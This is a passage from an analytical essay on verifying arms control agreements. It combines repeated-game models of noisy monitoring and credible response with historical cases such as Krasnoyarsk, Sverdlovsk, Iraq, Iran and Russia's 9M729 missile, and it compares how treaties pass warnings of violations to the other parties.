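In these games an inspector may miss a violation but never reports one that did not happen. Real monitoring systems produce false alarms, and faster information can then make cooperation harder. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) compared three changes to a repeated game in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*: making the players more patient, letting them change their behaviour more often, and giving them information sooner. With perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. With imperfect monitoring, patience still helps, but the other two changes reduce the scope for cooperation if the players are already patient.

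In an invented example, a monitoring system picks up an average of one suspicious signal a month if a party complies and two if it cheats, and the signals arrive at random. The other party can react after any month that has at least four signals, or wait six months and react if there have been at least ten in total.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm in six months | Chance of catching a cheat in six months |
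|---|---|---|
| React to four signals in any month | 11% | 60% |
| React to ten signals after six months | 8% | 76% |

Waiting is better in both respects because chance fluctuations partly cancel out over six months. False alarms are harmful in a repeated game because the threat to end cooperation deters only if the parties carry it out, so they will sometimes end cooperation with a party that did nothing wrong. The parties also benefit from not seeing the count of signals until the six months are over, because a party that knew there had been only two in the first five months could cheat in the sixth with little risk.

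The result applies to players who respond directly to a noisy signal. Governments can often investigate first, by asking for an explanation or a challenge inspection, which makes early information useful even if it is unreliable. They also can't wait past the response window for better evidence. If the window is four months, a test that takes six is useless, however accurate. Governments therefore do best to use fast, noisy information to start an investigation early, and to decide whether to punish as late as the response window allows.

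Announcing the rule in advance may also help. Avenhaus and Krieger note that when false alarms are unavoidable, an inspector who commits to a strategy can sometimes persuade a state to comply when it would otherwise have cheated.

### After detection, what?

All of these models assume that somebody responds. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought negotiators were paying too much attention to detection and too little to the response. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", writing that a violator will not be deterred if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts (2001), *Revisiting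 Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Political and economic sanctions might work on a cautious violator, but he thought they would be hard to keep up and were unlikely to be enough without military measures. He divided military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement. Punitive measures go further and leave the violator worse off than if there had never been an agreement, for example through an arms build-up.

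Iklé doubted that restorative measures would deter violations. A violator might expect to win if it went undetected and merely to be back where it started if it was caught. Iklé summed up this attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even".

His argument holds in the repeated game if the violator does not value the agreement much. Restoring the old situation gives the violator a payoff of *P*. If *P* is 2.5 instead of 1, so that an open race is almost as good for the violator as the agreement, the limit in the first example falls from 13 months to 4. A punitive response that lowered *P* to −5 would raise the limit to 31 months. But a restorative response can be enough to deter a party that gains a lot from the agreement, because losing those gains is itself a punishment.

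Punishment also burdens the country that carries it out. Iklé wrote that such a country must be ready for a "double sacrifice" of spending more on defence and risking a more intense arms race. He also foresaw that a government might decide not to endanger other, more promising policies by punishing a violation that had already succeeded.

A government can make its threat more believable by preparing the response in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped nuclear testing in late 1958, without a treaty. When the Soviet Union resumed atmospheric tests on 1 September 1961, the United States had not prepared to do the same. It resumed underground tests two weeks later, but did not begin a new series of atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union.

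In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, attached four conditions to their support, including that the United States remain able to resume atmospheric tests promptly. President Kennedy agreed, and the United States kept Johnston Atoll in the Pacific ready for such tests until Congress stopped paying for it in 1993.

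Keeping tests on standby shortened the last delay, between deciding to respond and responding. It also meant that the United States would already have paid much of the cost, including the base, before a president had to decide whether to resume testing. Resuming would therefore have cost less, and Soviet leaders could see that.

The standby capacity was still only a restorative measure, because the United States could have matched new Soviet tests but not erased what Soviet scientists learned from them. The Soviet Union never resumed atmospheric testing, but nobody knows how much the standby capacity contributed to that. Both countries could keep testing underground, which made cheating less attractive in any case.

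### When the threat does not work

A quick warning may fail to deter if one successful violation is decisive. The repeated game assumes that the response brings the violator down from *T* to *P*. If cheating gives it an advantage that nobody can reverse, it keeps *T* for good and has no later punishment to fear. The other parties can then deter it only through the chance of stopping it in time. If they succeed with probability *q*, and the payoffs now stand for final outcomes, the violator expects *q*·*P* + (1 − *q*)·*T*. It will comply if

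*q* ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *P*)

The fraction is the same as before, but it is now the chance of timely warning that the parties need: 50 per cent for *T* = 5 and 98 per cent for *T* = 101. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) uses a similar condition in a model of a pause in AI development, where no later response can undo a late breakout.

A 50 per cent chance of stopping a violation may deter a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway will succeed half the time. Parties that could not survive a successful violation need a much higher chance of stopping one than deterrence alone requires.

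The threat also fails if carrying it out would hurt the responder more than tolerating the cheating would. A party that discovers cheating can respond and receive *P*, or do nothing and receive *S*. In a prisoner's dilemma *P* is larger by definition, so responding is always better, but in practice *S* may be larger. Suppose that *S* is 0. The punitive response that lowered *P* to −5 deterred the violator for longer, but if the arms race hurts the responder just as much, the responder would rather put up with the cheating, and the violator can anticipate this. Making a punishment harsher therefore strengthens deterrence only up to the point where the responder would no longer carry it out. Responses that hurt the violator much more than the responder avoid this problem, as do those for which the responder has borne most of the burden in advance.

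Finally, a violator may expect the others to excuse it. If it puts the chance of any response at *k*, the original condition becomes

*k*·*δ*^*D* ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *P*)

In the first example, a party that is sure cheating would bring a response will comply if the response would come within 13 months. If it thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance of a response, the response must come within three months to deter it. Below 50 per cent, even immediate detection does not deter it. Better sensors then help only if they also make a response more likely, for example by producing evidence that is harder to dispute.

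A violator may have good reason for such optimism, especially if an agreement has many members. Roberts points out that cheating often threatens only a few of them. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian states took little interest in Iraq's.

Other governments may also distrust the evidence of a violation. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, but it could not convince many of its own allies, who became more sceptical of later American claims. Roberts adds that some governments must have found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the violator.

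## How quickly past violations were detected and answered

The table shows how long governments took in seven well-documented cases to notice a violation, accuse the violator in public and respond effectively. Each interval is measured from the start of the violation. A response counts as effective if it ended the violation or removed most of its benefit. The detection dates are the earliest on the public record, and intelligence agencies may have known sooner.

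| Violation | Start | What gave it away | First detection | Public accusation | Effective response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: oversized army | April 1920 | Inspectors | Within 3 months | Within 3 months | Partial, by 1922 (2 years) |
| Germany: secret arms work in the Soviet Union | 1922 | A German politician's speech | December 1926 (4 years) | December 1926 (4 years) | None before war in 1939 |
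| Soviet biological weapons | March 1975 | Exiles, later a defector | October 1979 (4½ years) | March 1980 (5 years) | Partial, 1992 (17 years) |
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | 1981 or 1982 | Satellites | July 1983 (1–2 years) | January 1984 (about 2 years) | September 1989 (7–8 years) |
| Iraq: secret nuclear programme | About 1982 | A lost war, a defector and inspectors | Mid-1991 (9 years) | July 1991 (9 years) | 1991–92 (9–10 years) |
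| North Korea: false plutonium declaration | May 1992 | Sampling | Summer 1992 (2–3 months) | February 1993 (9 months) | Partial, October 1994 (2½ years) |
| Iran: Natanz enrichment plant | About 2001 | Exiles | August 2002 (1–2 years) | August 2002 (1–2 years) | Temporary, January 2016 (15 years) |
| Iran: Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | Intelligence agencies | By September 2009 (3 years at most) | September 2009 (3 years) | Temporary, January 2016 (9–10 years) |
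| Russia: 9M729 missile | About 2008 | Flight tests | 2008 (within a year) | July 2014 (6 years) | None |

Iraq is the only case in the table where detection took longer than the response. In every other case, governments knew of the violation for about two years or more before they responded effectively, if they ever did.

### Violations that went unnoticed

Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb while IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting its declared nuclear sites. Some of the secret work went on in buildings next to the ones they inspected. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, traces the failure to the design of the inspections, which covered only what a state declared. The negotiators had assumed that secret plants would be too difficult for most states to build. They had also assumed that national intelligence agencies would find and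 report any that existed, but the agencies did not do so in Iraq.

Iraq's secret uranium enrichment was discovered as a result of the war over its 1990 invasion of Kuwait. After Iraq lost that war in early 1991, the UN Security Council sent inspectors with the right to go anywhere. A defector described machines that enriched uranium with large magnets, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed Iraqi trucks hauling them away. The response took only months, because the inspectors already had the authority to destroy what they found. Even so, the full extent of the nuclear programme became clear only after another defection in 1995, according to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018).

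The same case later produced the opposite error, a false alarm. Iraq destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the 1991 war, but without witnesses, and it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States and Britain concluded that it still had large stocks and invaded in 2003, but found almost none. Iraq was, however, still breaking its duty to account for the weapons.

The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme for longer. Its leadership approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The treaty took effect in March 1975 with no provision for inspections. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation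 called Biopreparat.

The first strong clue to the Soviet violation came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. The first report appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with ties to Soviet exiles. As more details emerged in early 1980, American analysts went back to their satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that they found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. The United States had collected this evidence within weeks of the accident but did not recognise it until exiles explained what to look for.

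Confirmation took much longer. In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* judged it highly probable that the site had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented in part, accepting that the accident involved weapons stocks but seeing too little evidence of current production. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reported that the department's spokesman spoke publicly that month of "disturbing indications" of a violation. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat.

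Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, found the Soviet explanation plausible and told a Senate hearing so in 1989. He changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The resulting paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the military site. The intelligence agencies thought they had answered the question within a year of the accident, but settling it required access to the city for an outside scientist, which came 13 years after the accident.

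The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme emerged only when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain in October 1989. The United States and Britain protested in the spring of 1990 and then pressed Soviet leaders up to 15 times by July 1991. They did so quietly because, according to slides from CISSM (2019), a research centre at the University of Maryland, they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who kept denying the programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992 and banned it by decree, but talks on access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

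The slides conclude that without verification a state can cheat successfully for 18 years. The lack of inspections helps explain why detection was slow. It explains less well why the United States and Britain could not get the programme verifiably closed in the years after 1989, even though they had a well-placed witness.

### Violations that others knew about

Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War had wide legal powers but could not fully use them. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and let the inspectors go anywhere in the country at any time. But a German liaison office, set up at the Allies' own request, warned sites before most surprise visits. Germany also refused almost all inspections in 1923, after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, its main industrial region.

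The inspectors still found many violations. Threats of occupation brought quick but partial compliance in the early 1920s, when Britain and France acted together. In December 1924 the inspectors listed several continuing violations, including a secretly rebuilt general staff. The Allies pulled troops out of part of the Rhineland in January 1926 anyway, and disbanded the inspectorate a year later with most of these issues unresolved. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described German violations at length in parliament. Koch and colleagues note that the Allies had long known about all of them except the secret cooperation with the Soviet Union, and that the speech changed nothing.

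Adolf Hitler renounced the limits openly in March 1935. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 per cent the size of Britain's, which legalised some of the violations. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, Britain and France only protested, partly because they overestimated German strength. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that a military response would have succeeded quickly. The Allies therefore still had time to act 16 years after the first violations. Better detection of banned weapons would not have helped, because their governments had decided not to act.

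In North Korea, detection was faster still. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but put off inspections until 1992. In May of that year it declared that it had extracted about 90 grams of plutonium in one operation. Within months, inspectors' samples showed that it had extracted plutonium several times. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty. An agreement with the United States in October 1994 froze its plutonium production but left open how much it already had. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States learned of a secret enrichment programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

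The two or three months in the table understate how long North Korea's violation went undetected. North Korea began extracting plutonium in about 1989, but inspectors learned of it some three years later, when American intelligence thought the country might already have enough for one or two bombs. North Korea had hidden the extraction, the most important step, by delaying inspections for six years.

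Iran's plants were discovered earlier in their development. An exile group revealed the Natanz site in August 2002, while Iran was still building it. Under the rules that then applied to Iran, building the plant without reporting it was not yet a violation, because the plant held no nuclear material. But the disclosure led inspectors to actual violations, including Iran's failure to report uranium it had imported in 1991. In September 2009 the United States, Britain and France exposed a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Iran began enriching uranium there more than two years later.

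Both warnings therefore came before the plants had produced much, and governments still had time to stop them. Iran suspended enrichment in late 2003 under European pressure, resumed it in 2006 and kept expanding it under UN sanctions. Only the 2015 nuclear deal, in force from January 2016, cut production at Natanz and ended enrichment at Fordow. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019.

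Russia deliberately confused the evidence about its 9M729 cruise missile. The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but it allowed tests at those ranges from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to the US intelligence chief's 2018 statement, ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this exception to test the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, and also tested it at less than 500 km from a mobile one. Together the tests let Russia develop a banned missile, though each kind looked legal on its own.

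American agencies noticed suspicious activity as early as 2008, but the government did not raise the matter with Russia until 2013 or announce a violation until July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* offers two explanations for the delay. Analysts may have disagreed about the missile's range, or Russia may not have exceeded the limit until a later test, perhaps in 2012 or 2013. If the second is right, confirmation was much faster than the table implies.

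To prove the violation, the United States also had to show that both launchers had fired the same missile. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that this required intercepted telemetry, the data that a missile transmits in flight, which would explain why the government was slow to publish its case. *After the INF Treaty* (Ryan, 2017) reports that American officials gave Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved but withheld the evidence from the public to protect their sources. Russia did not admit that the missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017.

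Russia deployed the missile in December 2016, almost two and a half years after the United States publicly accused it of violating the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that the US defence secretary, James Mattis, thought in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage, which may partly explain the slow US response. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. This allowed it to build similar missiles but did not make Russia give up any. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* reports that Russia has since added other intermediate-range weapons.

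### Two readings of Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they could not guide a nationwide missile defence. The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. For several years the Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space.

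The case of the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk looks like a success if judged by detection. The United States relied on national technical means, a state's own monitoring tools such as satellites, and its analysts found the radar in July 1983. A radar of this kind took five to seven years to build, so one begun in 1981 or 1982 would have been ready between 1986 and 1989, three to six years after the discovery. The United States insisted throughout that it would accept only dismantling. Gorbachev agreed in September 1989, and the radar never went into service.

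The radar case looks much worse when judged by enforcement. The response took six years from the discovery, as long as the most generous estimate of the time left before the radar could work. If the Soviet Union had kept building at its usual pace instead of stopping in 1987, it could have had a working radar before American pressure succeeded. That pressure was also weak. In 1986 President Reagan responded to Soviet violations mainly by continuing existing weapons programmes, and he took no measure aimed at the radar. In March 1987 he called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later, before the radar dispute was resolved.

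The violation also shows that near-certain detection may not deter a government from breaking a treaty. The Americans had thought the Soviets very unlikely to build such a radar because satellites would almost certainly detect it. Former Soviet officials say that their government knew the site broke the treaty but chose it because building on permafrost at a legal site further north would have been difficult and expensive. They expected the United States to treat the matter as a technicality. This fits Iklé's argument that violators fear the consequences of being caught rather than detection itself.

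Koch and colleagues credit the outcome to American persistence and Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West, and concede that the Soviet Union might have held out longer without him. The dates support the claim that detection worked, although analysts took a year or more to spot a building that would grow to 270 feet, probably because they had no reason to search that region. The claim that enforcement worked depends on a change of Soviet leadership that the United States could not have planned. The United States could also tolerate a slow response because the radar's military value was doubtful.

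### Why nuclear explosions are different

Outsiders detect nuclear tests far faster than they detected any of these violations. The International Monitoring System, a network of about 300 stations, picks up waves in the ground, sea and air as well as radioactive particles. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests, from 2006 to 2017. Seismic waves cross the earth in about 20 minutes, so analysts can estimate the location of an explosion within hours.

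A state cannot spread a nuclear explosion over several years or disguise it as civilian industry. Many countries also have their own sensors, so a government can convince others without revealing a spy or an intercept. The United States would have had to reveal such sources to convince others about Russia's 9M729 missile. Older sensors were less conclusive. In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash over the southern oceans, known as the Vela incident, and the evidence on whether it was a nuclear test is still mixed.

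A state that successfully tests a nuclear device already has a working one, so detecting the test quickly does not give timely warning of a bomb. Quick detection also did not lead to an effective response to North Korea, which carried out five more tests after its first despite Security Council resolutions demanding that it stop.

### Baker's review of the nuclear record

Baker's historical review covers how well governments and international agencies verified three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises not to acquire weapons, American–Russian limits on missiles and warheads, and test bans. The strongest widely used system of each kind had no known major failure and detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. Under the original safeguards, inspectors missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

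The record for declared sites is better. In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under these safeguards. Seven states sought nuclear weapons while they were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None acquired them as a member, but North Korea did after leaving.

These results are better evidence of whether violations were detected than of how quickly. Baker counts the 9M729 as a detected violation and tentatively judges American monitoring adequate, although six years passed between the first concerns and the public accusation. A programme that a government abandons before anyone finds it does not count as a major failure, even though the other parties had no warning of it.

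The strongest safeguards, those under the Additional Protocol, have also had few real tests. Governments created the protocol after the failure in Iraq to give inspectors wider access to undeclared sites. Baker found only one country, Iran, that had pursued weapons while applying it. Inspectors sampled three undeclared Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020 and found processed uranium at all three. The IAEA concluded in 2025 that the sites had belonged to a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, so the samples revealed it about 15 years late. The agency is also slow to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear activity. For 2021, it was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with the protocol in force.

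### What known violations leave out

Any list of past violations omits those that nobody has found, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose governments begin 20 violations in the same year, and outsiders discover one in each of the next 20 years. A historian writing after ten years would know of ten violations, with an average detection delay of 5.5 years. The average for all 20 is 10.5 years.

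Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain unknown. States that want a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually announce it, although Israel and South Africa were slow to do so. New leaders also tend to expose old secrets. Both reasons are weaker for programmes that stopped before producing a weapon, and the first hardly applies to biological weapons, since the Soviet Union never wanted to announce its own. The start dates of several violations in the table are known only because Germany and Iraq lost wars and the Soviet Union collapsed.

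The list also omits violations that governments considered and decided against. A state that expects quick detection and a firm response has good reason to comply, so known violations come disproportionately from states that expected neither. This creates the opposite bias, making detection and response look worse than they would be under a well-monitored agreement. Koch and colleagues accept that their four case studies may be a "skewed sample" because all involve cheating. GCSP's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report by an international group of experts, judged that most treaties were working well. One of them, on conventional forces in Europe, had eliminated over 80,000 pieces of military equipment. But compliance does not prove that monitoring deterred violations, since some governments would have complied without it.

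The well-known cases are also a biased sample, because long disputes attract more historians than those resolved sooner. This is one reason why responses look so slow. In 1987 the United States accused the Soviet Union of moving parts of a missile defence system to Gomel, where the treaty forbade them. The Soviet Union had destroyed the parts by February 1990, and few people remember the dispute.

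The seven cases are therefore not enough to estimate a detection rate or an average delay for future agreements. They show that detection and response can each be delayed by several years, even when the violation is visible to satellites or inspectors can go anywhere, and that a government can receive a warning in time and fail to use it. A party that relies on such a warning needs evidence that others will act on it, which a good record of detection does not provide.

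## How treaties pass a warning to the other parties

In most of these cases, one government or team of inspectors had the evidence first, and the other parties learned of it months or years later. A treaty can shorten this delay by specifying who must tell whom, and by when. Arms control agreements have used four main designs.

| Design | Who learns first | Deadlines in the text | Who can cause delay |
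|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sensors (test-ban treaty) | All parties at about the same time | 48 hours to answer another party's questions | A country that hosts a station |
| Inspectors who report to a board (IAEA) | The inspectors | No fixed number of days | The inspected state, the board and the Security Council |
| Two-party commission (SALT, INF, New START) | The party with better intelligence | At least two sessions a year (SALT, New START) or none (INF) | Either party |
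| Challenge inspection (Chemical Weapons Convention) | The party that requests it | 12 hours to stop an inspection, 108 hours to give access | The inspected state |

### Sensors that everyone can read

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has never taken effect because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the International Monitoring System, whose stations send their data to an International Data Centre in Vienna. The treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), requires the data centre to give every party "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to all the data, raw and processed. When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, member states received the first data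 in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test.

Staff at the nuclear test-ban treaty organization in Vienna don't decide whether to issue a warning, so they can't be pressed to withhold one. But each host country owns and operates the monitoring stations on its territory. In August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea, several Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity stopped sending data for days.

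The centre also leaves it to governments to judge what an event was. On 22 June 2020, a station in Kazakhstan recorded two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, from the direction of China's Lop Nor test site. The United States did not accuse China of a secret nuclear test until 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired. The Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber. China called the charge an excuse for the United States to resume testing.

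The CTBTO (2026) replied that its network can currently identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and that both events were far below that. The CTBTO could not determine their cause with confidence. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no conclusive evidence for or against a nuclear test.

Member states had access to the seismic data for more than five years before anyone made a public accusation. Shared sensors almost eliminate the time it takes to notify the other parties, but analysts still have to confirm what the signal means and governments have to decide how to respond. Better science may help analysts confirm signals. In September 2026 the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, as reported in The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment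 aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

### Inspectors, a board and the Security Council

IAEA inspectors report a suspected breach to the Director General, who passes the report to a board of 35 governments. The board decides whether the breach amounts to non-compliance. If it does, the board must call on the state to remedy it and must report it to all members and to the UN Security Council. The agency's statute requires these steps but doesn't specify a number of days for any of them.

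The board can move quickly. It referred North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April 1993, less than two months after the agency had demanded access to the two suspected waste sites. Iran's case took much longer. The Director General reported a long list of Iranian breaches in November 2003, but the board did not find non-compliance until September 2005 or refer Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. Part of this delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were using the threat of referral to keep Iran's enrichment suspended. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006.

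Without fixed rules, an accused state can argue about procedure. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* describes Iran's claim that its referral was invalid because inspectors had never used the word "non-compliance". The article rejects the claim but attributes some of the confusion to the board, because it had responded differently to breaches by South Korea and Egypt that were "effectively cases of non-compliance".

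An inspected state can also hold up the process by refusing access. Israel bombed a secret reactor in Syria in September 2007, and Syria let inspectors visit the site once, in June 2008. In August 2009 the Director General complained that Syria had "severely impeded" the investigation, Schulte writes in *Uncovering Syria's Covert Reactor*. The board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011, but the Security Council did nothing. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so a violator supported by one of them may face no response from the council.

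### Private talks between two parties

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, discussed suspected violations in private commissions. The Standing Consultative Commission handled the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, including the treaty on missile defences. The INF Treaty and New START each had a similar body. The side with the better satellites and spies usually noticed a problem first and chose when to raise it.

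Private talks work well if the accused state wants to keep the treaty. In early 1975 the United States complained to the commission that the Soviet Union was using an air-defence radar during missile tests, which could have breached the limits on missile defences. The activity stopped soon afterwards, and the Soviet Union never had to admit anything in public.

A commission has no neutral member to settle a dispute, and it cannot function if one side stays away. Russia called off a meeting of the New START commission in November 2022, a day before it was due to start. The INF commission had no regular schedule and first met to discuss Russia's 9M729 missile in November 2016, three and a half years after the United States raised the matter with Russia.

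Private talks also leave other countries uninformed. The missile threatened Europe more than the United States, but European governments were not members of the commission. The United States briefed its NATO allies in January 2014, eight months after it first confronted Russia.

### Inspections on demand

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the tightest deadlines of the four designs. A party that suspects another can demand an inspection of any site on the other's territory. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It can then negotiate exactly where they may go, but must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.

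The organisation's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop an inspection, and needs a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes, to do so. The inspection therefore goes ahead if any 11 members decline to block it. The test-ban treaty instead requires at least 30 of 51 council members to vote for an inspection, so 22 members can prevent one by voting against it or abstaining. This makes an accused state much safer under the test-ban rule if it has many allies on the council who would rather abstain than openly defend it.

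The test-ban treaty also allows more time. The head of the organisation must pass an inspection request to the accused state within six hours and to all other parties within 24. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, the council votes within 96 hours of the request, and inspectors arrive within six days. All parties therefore hear of the suspicion within a day, even if the council later rejects the inspection.

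Nobody can yet use the test-ban procedure, because the treaty is not in force. The chemical procedure has been available since 1997, but no party requested a challenge inspection in its first 28 years. When Britain accused Russia of a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, it asked the organisation to confirm what the substance was and did not demand an inspection in Russia. The deadlines start only when a government is willing to make an accusation, and doing so carries risks. A government that demands an inspection and finds nothing will look foolish, may have revealed what it knows, and can expect a demand in return.

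### Why a state that knows may not tell

None of these treaties obliges a government to report what it learns from its own spies and satellites, though the test-ban treaty lets a party base an inspection request on such information. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first hints of secret work, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to go and check. Inspectors therefore often depend on an agency for a lead.

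The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson write that a state that knows of a violation faces a "disclosure dilemma". Publishing the evidence would help to get the violator punished, but it would also reveal how the state got it. The violator could then change its telephones, arrest the informer or move the work underground. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* calls the resulting harm "adaptation costs".

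A country that learns how others monitor it can hide its activities better. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles taken by its U-2 spy planes. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, it did not reveal that Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer, was also informing it. Even so, a CIA memo the next year complained that the Soviets would now "know exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future". In the mid-1970s Soviet spies learned how well American satellites could pick up data from missile tests, and SIPRI's *Technology and politics* reports that the Soviet Union then began to encrypt the data.

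Governments can try to avoid the dilemma by publishing only their conclusions. Carnegie and Carson argue that inspectors cannot do much with a conclusion without knowing where it came from, and that other governments have little reason to believe an accuser with a stake in the outcome. Sharing the raw evidence only with governments they trust does not solve the problem either, because the United States might trust Britain and Australia with it but could need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

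Carnegie and Carson's answer is an international body that receives the secret evidence, checks it with its own experts and publishes only its conclusions. These carry more weight because the body has no stake in the dispute. The body does not need to be perfectly secure. One official told them that members of his organisation expected a few states to be able to hack into some of its systems, but shared information anyway because most other states could not.

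Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tested the idea on the IAEA. They found that states shared more intelligence after the agency improved its protection of secrets, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The second result is harder to accept than the first, because other things that discourage secret plants, such as wider inspection rights, also changed after the Cold War.

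Secrecy has drawbacks too. A state that supplies intelligence chooses which violations to reveal, and so influences whom the agency investigates. The agency also risks being used in somebody else's campaign. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a document on its nuclear programme to the Associated Press. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) took the leak as a reminder that the IAEA must handle intelligence from governments with care.

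Some governments stay silent for reasons that secure storage of their intelligence would not remove. Israel had photographs from inside the Syrian reactor by spring 2007 and showed them to the United States, but neither country told the IAEA before Israel bombed the reactor. Israel wanted to surprise Syria, and a warning to the agency could have reached the Syrian government. The United States briefed the IAEA in April 2008, seven months after the bombing.

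A government may also fear what the other parties would do with the warning. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare*, argue that news of a violation can lead others to break the rules, because cheating now seems common or because the violation threatens them directly. In their model, a powerful state that discovers a violation publicises it if it can force the violator to stop. If it cannot, it does better to hide the violation to keep others from imitating it. They find this pattern in declassified American records on nuclear programmes. In 1978, for example, the United States had clear signs that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret weapons programme but did not publish them.

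Relying on a better-informed ally for warning is a serious risk. The country that a violation threatens most is also the one most likely to respond by arming itself, which gives the ally a strong reason not to tell it. Shared sensors avoid this problem for the violations they can detect, because no single government controls all the data.

### Announced withdrawal

A party that wants to escape a treaty's limits can also leave openly. Most arms control treaties allow this after a period of notice, during which the limits still apply. The notice is itself a warning, with no detection delay and nothing to confirm. If the notice period is *N* and the party obeys the limits until it ends, the others have enough time if

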